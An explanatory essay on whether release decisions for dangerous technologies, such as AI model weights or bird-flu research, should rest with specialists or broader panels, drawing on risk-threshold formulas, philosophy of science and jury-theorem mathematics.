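# Who should deliberate on releasing a powerful technology: specialists alone or a broader panel

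## What a release decision involves

A release decision determines whether, when, in what form and to whom to make a technology, an AI model or a research result available. It becomes difficult when what might be released is both useful and dangerous. If a laboratory learns which mutations would let a bird flu virus spread between mammals, health agencies could use the finding to watch for those mutations in the wild, but somebody with bad intentions could use it to try to build the virus. An AI model that finds security flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in.

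Sometimes a single researcher or executive decides. Often a panel decides or gives advice, and people disagree about who should sit on it. A specialist has working knowledge of the technology being judged or of a harm it could cause. An expert on epidemics who has never trained an AI model is a specialist when the worry is that a model could help someone make a pathogen. A nonexpert is a panel member without such knowledge, whether a lay citizen, a representative of an affected group or a professional from another field. The labels depend on the case, so a virologist becomes a nonexpert when the panel considers a model that can attack computer networks. The members of a narrow panel share a field, training and interests. A broader panel includes both specialists and nonexperts.

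### From internal use to published weights

The developer of an AI model has four main options. It can keep the model for internal use, or let selected testers try it. It can sell access through an interface, so that customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's own computers. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with enough computing power can then download and run. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides this range into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private, so their models are not fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore calls them "open-weight" rather than "open source".

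A developer can also move through the options in turn. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, recommend releasing a model in stages, with a condition at each stage, such as passing a safety test. They also count publishing a paper as a release, because a well-funded reader might rebuild a model from a sufficiently detailed description.

Release options differ most in what the developer can take back. A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can watch how people use it and close accounts, but can do neither once the weights are published. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) says that open release has no "undo" function, and that users can keep running a flawed version for as long as they like or train the model further to remove its safeguards. A developer can always publish a closed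 model's weights later but cannot withdraw them afterward. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. Employees of Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself, helped write that paper, so the point does not come only from opponents of open models.

Giving access only to selected testers is partly reversible. The developer can end their access but can't take back what they have learned or copied, and one leak can make a limited release public. Solaiman records that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the developer opened a version on its own servers.

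A research paper offers a shorter list: full text, redacted text, or no publication.

| Option for an AI model | Nearest counterpart for a paper | What the developer or journal can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | No publication | Everything, and a wider release stays possible |
| Selected testers | Redacted text, with the details going only to approved readers | Further access, though not what people have already learned or copied |
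| Paid access through an interface | None | Further access, though not the answers customers already have |
| Published weights | Full text | Nothing |

Redaction is harder to arrange than the table suggests. A 1985 US presidential directive provides no middle option between leaving the results of fundamental research open and classifying them, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) explain in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*. Both served on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that when the board asked for redacted versions of two bird flu papers, with the details reserved for people who needed them, nobody had the authority to decide who those people were.

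Withholding information can also delay research. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery of a new botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence, because no existing antitoxin seemed to work against it and the sequence would have made the toxin easy to produce. Without the sequence, other laboratories could neither check the finding nor start on a treatment. Some of them later obtained samples of the organism and found that existing antitoxins did neutralise the toxin. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, conclude from the episode that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. The journal could have reversed its decision at any time by printing the sequence, but that would not have recovered the time already lost.

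### Three questions in every release decision

Somebody has to answer three questions, whatever the option. What can the technology do, and how likely is serious harm? How much risk is acceptable, for what benefit and to whom? Who is entitled to decide?

Technical deliberation is discussion of what a technology can do and how likely its effects are. For an AI model, it covers tests of dangerous abilities, the people who might misuse them and the defences those people would face. The assessment depends on how the model is released. Tse and colleagues would judge a model with published weights by the most that a well-funded misuser could make it do through further training, whereas a developer that keeps the model behind an interface can judge it with the safeguards in place. A professional team can remove the safeguards from published weights and put the altered model online, where ordinary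 users can benefit from it without special skill.

Specialists do not always agree. For experiments that make viruses more transmissible, Imperiale and Casadevall cite some calculations that make a grave accident likely in the near future and others that put the probability near zero. AI companies have little data on past incidents, and many estimate only marginal risk, the increase over some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how widely their baselines vary. The choice of baseline can determine the release decision. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that if each company includes the models it expects from its rivals in the baseline, each can call its own contribution small while all of them are reckless together.

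Policy deliberation is discussion of what should be done, including how much risk is acceptable, for whom and on whose authority. Its central quantity is the risk threshold, the probability of serious harm above which the panel refuses release. AI companies more often use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require extra safeguards, because they can measure a model's abilities more reliably than the risk it poses. But a company that sets a capability threshold still accepts some level of risk, whether or not it has worked out how much.

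Setting the threshold requires judgments that no measurement of the technology can supply. Koessler and colleagues list some of them: how much to value a human life, how much weight to give future generations, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Regulators of older industries accept very different levels of risk. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the accepted yearly likelihood ranges from one in a million, in British rules for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels, a difference of a factor of 100,000. Differences in benefit and in the cost of prevention may justify part of the gap, but people can disagree about these too.

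*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* places the choice of criteria before the risk assessment. A company that wants to release and has already seen the risk estimate has an incentive to judge the risk acceptable. Fixing the threshold in advance removes that incentive but gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate.

### Why agreement on the risk does not settle the decision

Suppose that everyone accepts the same estimate of harm. Let B be the benefit if release goes well, L the loss if it causes serious harm, and p the probability of that harm, and let withholding count as zero. Release goes well with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

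(1 − p)B − pL

and this is positive when

p < B / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the risk threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the loss to the benefit, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

Suppose two panels agree that p = 2%. The first counts the loss as 20 times the benefit, so its threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, and it releases the technology. The second counts the loss as 100 times the benefit, so its threshold is 1/101, or 1.0%, and it withholds the technology. With the benefit set at 1, release is worth 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58 to the first panel and 0.98 − 2.00 = −1.02 to the second. Both panels have the same information and calculate correctly, but they disagree because they weigh the loss differently.

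More testing would bring them to the same decision only if it moved the estimate a long way. Both would release at 0.5% and withhold at 6%, but they would disagree anywhere between 1.0% and 4.8%, however good the evidence. Tse and colleagues likewise expect real developers to reach different conclusions about the same model because they tolerate different amounts of risk.

The formula comes from medicine, where Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer used a reversed version for patients with an uncertain diagnosis. In their version, p is the probability of disease, and the doctor treats when p is above the threshold. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested the idea on 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians. They described patients who might have a blood clot in the lung, kept the probability of a clot at 50%, and varied the benefits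 and harms of treatment. In the basic case, 98% chose to treat. When treatment offered less benefit relative to its harm, 39% did.

The participants also rated how much they would regret leaving a sick patient untreated, compared with treating a patient who had no clot. For the basic case alone, the ratio of the two ratings ranged from 0.75 to 49.5, which corresponds to thresholds of 57% and 2%. People with medical training who read the same description therefore differed widely in how they weighed the two errors, though the sample was small and the patients were imaginary. The participants also did not always follow the formula. On the published figures for benefit and harm, treatment was the right choice even in the case where most of them withheld it. The formula is more useful for revealing disagreement than for predicting what people will do. The original medical model did not explicitly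 include the decision-maker's values, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) set out to add in *The threshold model revisited*.

The formula adds everybody's gains and losses into one sum, but the people who bear the loss may not be the people who benefit. For a group that would suffer the harm and gain nothing, B is zero and so is the threshold. A panel can still decide to release, but it would be deciding that this group should carry a risk for the sake of others, and it can't use the estimate of p to make that judgment.

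Each release option has its own B, L and p. Suppose access for selected testers brings a fifth of the full benefit and cuts the probability of harm to 0.1%, with the loss as large as before. For the panel that counts the loss as 100 times the full benefit, this limited release is worth about 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so it would approve access for the testers but not full release. The other panel would still prefer full release. Panels that seem to disagree about whether to release may disagree only about how widely to release. If the estimate of p is doubtful, that is a further reason to begin with an option that the developer can reverse.

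### Who is entitled to decide

The organisation that built a model currently makes most of the decisions about its release, as Solaiman observed in 2023. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, but note that for now companies set them implicitly each time they release a model.

A panel can either advise the people who decide on a release or make a binding decision itself. Liang and colleagues proposed an advisory board for researchers who want access to a model. At least three reviewers, including the developer, would read each request, and the board would recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer it. The developer would make the final decision, but the wider research community could see when it had gone against the board's advice.

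Even a binding panel cannot control people outside its authority. If several laboratories have the same dangerous finding, the most permissive one decides for all of them. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* points out that a single well-meaning scientist can release such a finding permanently.

There are two main views on who should decide whether to release a powerful technology. One is that specialists should decide alone, because they understand the technology and the harm it could do. The other is that nonexperts should help judge whether the risks are acceptable, because a release imposes those risks on people outside the field.

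## The case for specialists alone and the case for a broader panel

People who would leave release decisions to specialists usually cite competence, speed, secrecy, and protection from panic and politics. People who want a broader panel tend to give versions of three reasons that the policy scholar Daniel Fiorino set out in 1990: public participation improves the judgment, decision-makers owe it to those who bear the risk, and it helps a decision win acceptance. Much of the disagreement is about whether specialists can estimate a risk without bringing in their own values. If they can, a narrow panel could do at least the technical part alone.

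### Reasons to let specialists decide alone

Jason Brennan, a political philosopher, makes a general argument from competence in *Against Democracy* (2016). Suppose jurors ignored the evidence, or could not follow it, and convicted the defendant anyway. Punishing the defendant on their verdict would be unjust. Brennan thinks the same holds for any political body that makes serious decisions for other people, and he calls this the competence principle. He doubts that most voters meet it, so he is willing to consider "epistocracy", a system that gives more political power to people who know more. He is writing about elections, but the argument adapts easily to a release panel:

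1. A release can expose many people to serious harm without their consent.
2. Nobody should impose such a decision on others without being competent to make it.
3. Judging a release competently takes technical knowledge that nonexperts lack.
4. Therefore nonexperts should not take part in the decision.

Technical knowledge covers only part of the decision, however. The panel also has to settle how much risk is acceptable, and virologists have no special training in that, so a panel of them could fail Brennan's own test. Real juries consist of laypeople who listen to expert witnesses, and courts treat these jurors as competent. The philosopher David Estlund objects that knowing more does not give anyone the right to command. A doctor may know better than a patient what the patient should eat, but can't order the patient to eat it. Brennan accepts this point and claims only that incompetent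 people should not rule. That would exclude an ignorant panel, but not nonexperts who had learned what they needed to know.

Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, collects arguments on both sides of this question as it applies to AI. One of them, which she takes from Étienne Klein, is that scientists establish truths by testing them, and a majority vote cannot make a claim true. Her example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when epidemiologists' expertise overrode public opinion on lockdowns. The example only partly supports the argument, because epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but governments had to weigh those infections against lost schooling and income, and they could not do that with an epidemiological model.

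One argument for leaving the decision to specialists is speed. Public deliberation takes longer than AI developers take to produce the next model, and a decision that comes too late may be useless, so the people who already understand the technology should make it. The 150 citizens in the French Citizens' Convention on Climate did need seven sessions over several months to draft climate measures. But nonexperts could help set the risk threshold months before a model is finished and leave specialists to apply it when the model is ready. Speed is therefore a better reason to exclude nonexperts from an emergency decision than from setting the rules that govern it.

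Secrecy matters most when the details are dangerous. A panel has to see some of them to judge the risk, each additional reader is another possible leak, and nobody can undo a leak. This is a good reason to keep the panel small, but a weaker reason to limit it to people who already know the details. A nonexpert who passes a background check is no more likely to leak than a specialist who does, and can judge whether a risk is acceptable from a description of the likely harm, without learning how to cause it.

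Secrecy also makes it easy to hide harm from the people who suffer it. *Inserting the Public into Science* (Douglas, 2005) describes the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, which opened in 1944. For about forty years the public received reassuring press releases. Documents that came out in the 1980s revealed leaking tanks of radioactive waste and a deliberate release of radioactive iodine in the late 1940s. The military had reasons to keep plutonium production secret, but the secrecy also kept the neighbours from objecting to what the plant did to them.

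The last argument for specialists alone is that nonexperts are easier to frighten and manipulate. Ter-Minassian notes that the public hears both exaggerated threats and exaggerated promises about AI, and that inclusive processes may give way to populist pressure. On this view, a panel of specialists would keep to the evidence. The best reply is that specialists face their own pressures, since they may depend on the industry for jobs or research money, and members of a narrow panel are likely to share that dependence. Apparent panic may also reflect different stakes, because someone who would suffer the loss and gain little from the release has good reason to be more cautious than the developer. Nonexperts may still be prone to panic, but excluding them doesn't rid a panel of bias.

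### Fiorino's three reasons for a broader panel

Douglas lists Fiorino's reasons under the names later writers used for them: substantive, normative and instrumental. The substantive reason is that participation improves the judgment. People who live with a hazard know things about it that specialists don't, and a panel with more of the relevant facts will usually judge better.

Douglas's best example comes from Valdez, Alaska, where tankers load oil. After the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, a citizens' council and the oil industry each used their own experts, and neither side trusted the other's. By 1995 they were arguing about which tugs should escort the tankers, and they agreed to pay for a single risk assessment together with the government agencies involved. A steering committee with representatives of all three met fifteen times to direct the researchers. The committee found that existing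 shipping records were too poor for the risk models and helped get better ones. One of the researchers said the process had produced data the team had not thought available and had forced it to explain its assumptions "in painful detail". All sides accepted the result, and in 1997 one of the new tugs went into service.

The Valdez council had its own experts on the research team, so its lay members don't deserve all the credit. A specialist panel might also have collected the same local facts by calling witnesses, without giving them any power over the study. This is the strongest reply to the substantive reason for a broader panel, but it is weaker when specialists don't know which questions to ask, because they won't know which witnesses to call either.

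The normative reason for a broader panel is fairness. People who impose a risk on others owe them a say in it, and a release imposes risks on people outside the field. But a pathogen or a published AI model could affect almost everybody. No panel can include them all, and a dozen citizens drawn by lot have no mandate from the rest. Douglas concedes that unelected citizens cannot bind a government on policy. Someone who accepts the fairness argument might therefore prefer a specialist panel that answers to an elected body.

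The instrumental reason for a broader panel is that people resist decisions they had no part in, and enough resistance makes a decision fail. The evidence comes from waste sites and oil terminals, which need some cooperation from their neighbours. This reason is weaker for release decisions because a developer can publish a model's weights without anyone's cooperation, although a hostile public may later demand stricter laws. Public acceptance also doesn't show that a decision was right.

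Participation can make distrust worse if the organisers ignore what participants say. When the US Department of Energy assessed the danger that Hanford posed to the Columbia River, it gave tribal and other local representatives seats on the management team. They wanted a more comprehensive study than the department did, so the department split the project in two. It had its contractor do a quick screening study and let the representatives design the larger one. The department then rejected their design, which included a citizens' board that would approve every assumption before the analysts used it.

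### Whether specialists can leave values out

A narrow panel could still handle the technical questions alone if its members could answer them without judging what matters and how much. The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that they cannot. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he starts from the claim that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

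Statisticians make this choice when they set a significance level. They usually set it at 5%, though no theorem shows that this is the right number, and at that level a test of a harmless substance will wrongly show an effect one time in twenty. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they thought that was sure enough, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

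If Rudner is right, specialists who announce that a technology is "safe" have already decided how much risk is acceptable, perhaps without noticing. People outside the field would then have a claim to take part in the announcement, or at least to tell the specialists beforehand how bad they think each mistake would be.

Three years later another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, responded in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) by denying that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. Given the test results, the probability that the batch is clean might be high enough to justify inoculating a pet monkey but too low to justify inoculating a child. A scientist who declares the batch clean or not clean will mislead either the doctor or the vet. If the scientist gives both the probability, each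 can weigh the consequences and decide.

This division fits the threshold formula, in which specialists supply the probability of harm and others supply the values of the benefit and the loss. On Jeffrey's view, a panel of specialists could work alone as long as it only estimated the probability. Who should assign the values and decide on release is a separate question, on which the specialists have no special claim.

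Rudner had foreseen this answer. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 2%, and needs to be sure enough of that too. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. He also admitted that his proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a probability, and that it looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without assigning them probabilities. He thought these difficulties might defeat his own position but would not save Rudner's.

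In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele later agreed with the critics that Rudner's argument had gaps, but concluded that scientists who advise governments still have to make value judgments, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. For example, an adviser who has to call a risk "low", "medium" or "high" must decide where one label ends and the next begins.

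Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists make choices with foreseeable consequences long before they have a probability to report. Her example is dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they dosed rats with dioxin for two years and then looked for liver tumours. To interpret such a study, scientists must choose a significance level. A strict level will miss more real harms, which leads to weak regulation, while a lax one will raise more false alarms, which costs industry money. Using more rats would reduce both errors, but even a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

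Someone then has to decide what counts as a tumour. Pathologists examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times, in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and got different counts from the same tissue. The seven members of the 1990 team, which a contractor assembled at the paper industry's request, could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they voted and called four votes a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their count. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have removed the problem, because they could recognise the liver damage from the two higher doses under the microscope.

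The scientists also needed a model of what happens at low doses. Some assumed that dioxin causes no cancer below a certain dose, and others assumed that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears. The rat experiments could not show which assumption was right, because with 50 females at each dose, an extra risk of one in 100 would produce no additional tumours about 60% of the time. Yet countries that assumed a safe dose allowed roughly 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

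A similar choice could decide the release of an AI model. Suppose that evaluators collect 200 of its answers to questions about making a pathogen, and find 4 that are clearly dangerous and 12 that are borderline. The share of dangerous answers is 2% if they leave out the borderline ones and 8% if they include them. If their estimate of the probability of serious harm rises in proportion, from 2% to 8%, a panel with a threshold of 4.8% would release the model at the lower figure and withhold it at the higher one. The evaluators would then have decided the release by how they classified 12 answers, though the panel might believe the decision was its own.

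The pathologists' disagreement in Douglas's example shows that they had to use judgment, but not that their values caused the different counts. Her main claim, however, is about what scientists ought to do. When they must make an uncertain choice and can foresee who would suffer from a mistake, they should take that harm into account. In her 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, she distinguishes this indirect role for values from a direct one. A scientist may demand more evidence before calling a chemical harmless because a mistake would hurt people, but may not call it harmful because that would be convenient. She sees little need to consider values when the uncertainty is negligible or a mistake would have no effect outside the laboratory.

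A follower of Jeffrey could ask the scientists to report every version of their results, counting the borderline slides both ways and calculating with and without a safe dose. That works for two or three choices, but ten choices with two options each would give 1,024 versions, and the scientists would have to decide which to show. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, adds that their estimates of uncertainty can also be wrong, so they would still have to judge whether the estimates were good enough. Jeffrey had discussed this problem in only a paragraph, without claiming to have solved it, although Douglas believed that none of Rudner's critics had addressed it.

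Douglas also rejects letting nonexperts take over the value judgments. Outside overseers would have to follow the research at every stage and have the power to change it, and she expects that scientists would resent them and think less about consequences themselves. Some dangers are also visible only to specialists. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists realised that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a danger that few people outside Los Alamos could have thought of or assessed. Hans Bethe worked out that the chance was infinitesimally small.

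Douglas's position suggests that a release panel should include nonexperts who work alongside the specialists during the assessment and can ask about the consequences of a false alarm and of a missed danger. Bringing them in only to vote on a finished estimate would be too late. They would not need to attend every meeting, since most technical choices hardly change the estimate. Douglas leaves open how diverse the group should be and what expertise it should have.

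### Knowledge without a degree

These arguments assume that everyone knows who the specialists are. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans questioned that in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They thought their colleagues had given good reasons for letting more people into technical decisions but had not explained where to stop. Collins and Evans set the limit by experience, so that anyone who has worked with a subject long enough to contribute to it counts as an expert, with or without a qualification. They also recognise people who can't do the work themselves but have spent enough time with those who do to discuss it competently.

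Collins and Evans separate a technical phase, in which people work out what is true, from a political phase, in which they decide what to do about it. They would admit only people with relevant expertise to the technical phase. In the political phase, everyone has a claim to be heard, and a specialist's preference counts no more than anyone else's. Ter-Minassian cites Collins and Evans among the defenders of a hierarchy of expertise, which is fair for technical questions, but their hierarchy places some people whom a ministry would call laypeople near the top.

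Supporters of a broader panel usually cite Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills where the sheep grazed. The British government banned the sale of sheep from the area and expected the ban to last three weeks. Government scientists had relied on what they knew about clay soils, which hold caesium so that plants do not take it up. The Cumbrian hills have acidic, peaty soils, where grass can still take it up. The government extended the ban, and the last restrictions in Cumbria ended only in 2012.

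The farmers knew how hill sheep behave, though they knew no more than the scientists about the chemistry of caesium. In one experiment, scientists spread a mineral that absorbs caesium on several plots and fenced sheep on each to compare the results. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would lose condition in a pen, which would spoil the comparison. The scientists went ahead and later abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

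This case supports including people with relevant practical experience, though it is often cited in favour of lay participation more generally. The farmers were specialists without formal qualifications, because they had a working knowledge of how the contamination would affect a hill farm. A Londoner picked at random would have known nothing useful about hill sheep. By the same reasoning, a panel judging an AI model able to attack water systems might need someone who runs a small waterworks and knows how long its software goes without repairs, but the case gives no reason to include someone with no connection to the subject.

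In a 2003 reply, Wynne objected to how Collins and Evans had used his work. He argued that they took the technical question as given, when people often disagree about what the question is. The scientists in Cumbria wanted to know how the caesium from Chernobyl would behave, while many farmers wanted to know whether the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant had contaminated their land years before. Whoever chooses between those questions also determines whose experience is relevant, and Collins and Evans offer no clear reason to leave that choice to the experts.

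### Dividing the work between citizens and experts

Douglas recounts that the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended a strict separation in its 1983 report on risk assessment, with scientists estimating risks as free from values as possible before anyone discussed what to do about them. In its 1996 report, *Understanding Risk*, the Council recommended a looser separation, in which citizens and scientists would interact from the start so that their discussion could shape the analysis and be informed by it.

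Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, keeps a version of the separation in which citizens choose society's aims, while experts and officials work out the means. He also holds that politicians may disagree about policy but should not base it on theories that no competent body of experts accepts. On a release panel that followed this model, nonexperts would decide which harms matter most and how much risk to accept for what benefit, and specialists would judge whether a particular release stays within those limits.

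People do not always know their aims before they hear about the means, though. A citizen might want "no added risk" until a doctor explains which treatments that would delay. Citizens must also be able to tell whether the experts are pursuing the aims they were given. For this, Christiano relies on people who share some of the experts' knowledge, such as well-informed politicians and advocates, who can question the experts and explain the answers to others.

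In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Philip Kitcher imagines representatives of a society's different outlooks deciding which research to pursue. They start with their own preferences, then revise them after learning from specialists what each project might achieve and listening to one another's needs. He calls science "well ordered" when it follows the agenda they would choose. He rejects both leaving the agenda to scientists and putting it to a vote of uninformed citizens.

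He offers this as a standard rather than a procedure, since no real group could represent every outlook or learn everything relevant. For decisions about release, the standard supports a panel in which specialists hear what the nonexperts need before giving advice, and the nonexperts form their judgment only after the specialists have briefed them. But nonexperts who learn everything from one group of specialists may absorb that group's priorities along with its facts, and the broader panel would then think much like a panel of specialists alone.

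### What surveys of specialists and the public can show

Americans seem to want some part in these decisions. In a 2020 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 64.6% of US adults said the public should have a say in how society applies research and technology, and 27.8% agreed that scientists should be able to do research without consulting the public. Dietram Scheufele, Dominique Brossard and Todd Newman report these figures in Civil Beat's *Experts Alone Can't Handle AI* (2023), and add that in 2022 their group surveyed almost 2,200 researchers who had published on AI. Of these, 90.3% expected AI to have unintended consequences and 75.9% thought society was unprepared for its effects. The researchers and the public answered different questions, so the figures cannot measure a gap between them, but the researchers' answers do show that knowing about AI does not make people complacent about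 it.

In 2024, the Pew Research Center put the same questions to 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom it found among authors and presenters at AI conferences (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a very or somewhat positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Similarly, 76% of the experts and 24% of the public expected AI to do them personally more good than harm. The two groups were much closer on regulation, where more than half of each worried that the government would do too little.

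The gap could reflect public ignorance or expert bias, and the survey cannot show which. People who know more about AI may have better reasons for optimism. But people who were already optimistic about AI are also more likely to have made a career in it, and their careers give them a reason to stay optimistic.

Both groups could also be right about their own futures, since AI researchers may well gain from AI while other workers lose. And calling AI's overall effect "positive" involves a value judgment as well as a forecast. Two people who expect the same medical advances and job losses can still disagree about whether the overall effect is good, just as two panels with the same estimate of harm can disagree about whether to release a technology.

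To find out who is mistaken, researchers would need to ask each group questions whose answers can be checked later, such as how likely an AI system is to contribute to a particular kind of accident by a given date. The results would show which group forecasts better, but not how much harm is worth accepting for the benefits.

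## How membership changes a panel's accuracy

Some of the questions before a release panel have right answers, such as whether a published AI model will help someone carry out a serious attack within two years. These answers alone do not settle the decision, but a panel that gets them wrong is likely to decide badly by anyone's values. How often a panel gets them right depends on how accurate each member is and how similar the members' mistakes are.

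### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest result about group accuracy, his jury theorem, in 1785. It applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that each member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that members' mistakes are independent, so one member being wrong doesn't make another more or less likely to be wrong. Under these assumptions, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

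Take nine members who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9, which is 0.901.

The panel is right about 90% of the time, although each member is right only 70% of the time. By the same theorem, if each member were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 27% of the time, and the panel would do better to let one member decide.

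New members can improve a panel's accuracy even if they are less accurate than the existing members. If the panel adds two nonexperts who are each right 65% of the time, and their mistakes are also independent, its accuracy rises from 90.1% to 91.1%. If they are each right only 55% of the time, the panel's accuracy falls to 88.9%. At about 60%, adding them makes no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that weaker members lower the average competence, but a larger group can more easily outvote an individual's mistake.

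Real panels rarely meet the independence condition. Their members read the same reports, learned the same methods and may sit in the same hot, noisy room. A secret ballot stops them from copying one another's votes but doesn't remove these common influences, so evidence that misleads one member probably misleads the others.

Suppose that in five cases out of six the shared evidence is sound, and each of the nine members is right 80% of the time. In the sixth case it is misleading, and each is right 20% of the time. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is now right in 82% of cases instead of 90%. Adding more members who rely on the same evidence could not raise that above 83%, because a large enough group would be wrong whenever the evidence was misleading.

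### What an outsider adds to an estimate

Correlated error is the tendency of similar judges to be wrong in the same direction on the same case. Its effect is easiest to calculate when the members estimate a number, such as how many serious incidents a release would cause, and the panel takes the average. Assume first that nobody is biased, so each person's errors cancel out over many cases. Choose the units so that each specialist's error has a variance, or average squared size, of 1. Let r be the correlation between any two specialists' errors, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are identical. The average of n specialists then has an error variance of

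(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

If one specialist's estimate has a variance of 1, the average of nine independent specialists' estimates has a variance of 0.11. If their errors are correlated at r = 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, the variance is 0.644, which is higher than the 0.5 for two independent specialists. Adding a tenth similar specialist lowers it only to 0.640, and no number of them could bring it below 0.6.

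Now add an outsider as the tenth member instead. The outsider's errors have twice the variance of a specialist's but are uncorrelated with theirs. The variance of the panel's average becomes

(81 × 0.644 + 2) / 100 = 0.542.

Adding the outsider improves the panel far more than adding another specialist would, even though the outsider is the least accurate judge on it. Replacing one of the nine specialists with the outsider gives a variance of 0.538, so the improvement doesn't depend on making the panel larger. On the ten-person panel, the best weight for the outsider's estimate is about 24%, more than twice an equal share, because the nine specialists largely repeat one another.

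An outsider makes the simple average less accurate than the nine specialists' own if the variance of the outsider's errors is above about 12.2. At that threshold, the outsider's typical errors are about three and a half times as large as a specialist's, which is quite possible for someone who doesn't understand the question. Even the original outsider stops helping if the correlation between their errors and the specialists' rises above about 0.4. The correlation could easily be that high for someone from another field who learns everything about the technology from the specialists in the room.

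Suppose all nine specialists share a bias, tending to estimate one unit too low because they rely on the same safety tests. This raises the panel's average squared error by the square of the bias, from 0.644 to 1.644. Adding an unbiased outsider lowers it to 1.352, but adding one who relies on the same tests, and so shares the bias, lowers it only to 1.542. The average squared error can't fall below 1, however many people with the same bias join. An outsider's own bias can also do harm. If their estimates are consistently more than 3.2 units too high or too low, they would make an otherwise unbiased panel less accurate.

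The American social scientist Scott Page is known for a related formula, the diversity prediction theorem. If T is the true value, xᵢ is each member's estimate and x̄ is their average, then

(x̄ − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)².

The squared error of a group's average equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. If a release will cause 20 incidents and three specialists estimate 10, 12 and 14, their average is 12 and the group's squared error is 64, which is the average individual squared error (66.7) minus the variance (2.7). If an outsider who estimates 32 replaces the specialist who estimated 14, the average rises to 18 and the group's squared error falls to 4, even though the outsider's estimate is further from the truth than any specialist's.

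Page argues from models of this kind, in *Making the Difference*, that people with diverse tools can outperform people of high individual ability at prediction as well as problem solving. But the formula holds for any set of estimates, even when diversity has made the panel less accurate. If the outsider says 2 instead of 32, including the outsider raises the spread from 2.7 to 18.7, but the group's squared error also rises, from 64 to 144, because the individual errors grow by more than the spread. Romaniega (2023) objects in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that ability and diversity do not play symmetrical roles in the formula. If every member's estimate is right, the group must be right, but a wide spread of estimates does not guarantee an accurate group estimate. The outsider who says 32 helps because that estimate is too high and the specialists' are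 too low. Someone choosing the panel wouldn't know that in advance, and could only look for people with different reasons for being wrong.

### Hong and Page's theorem

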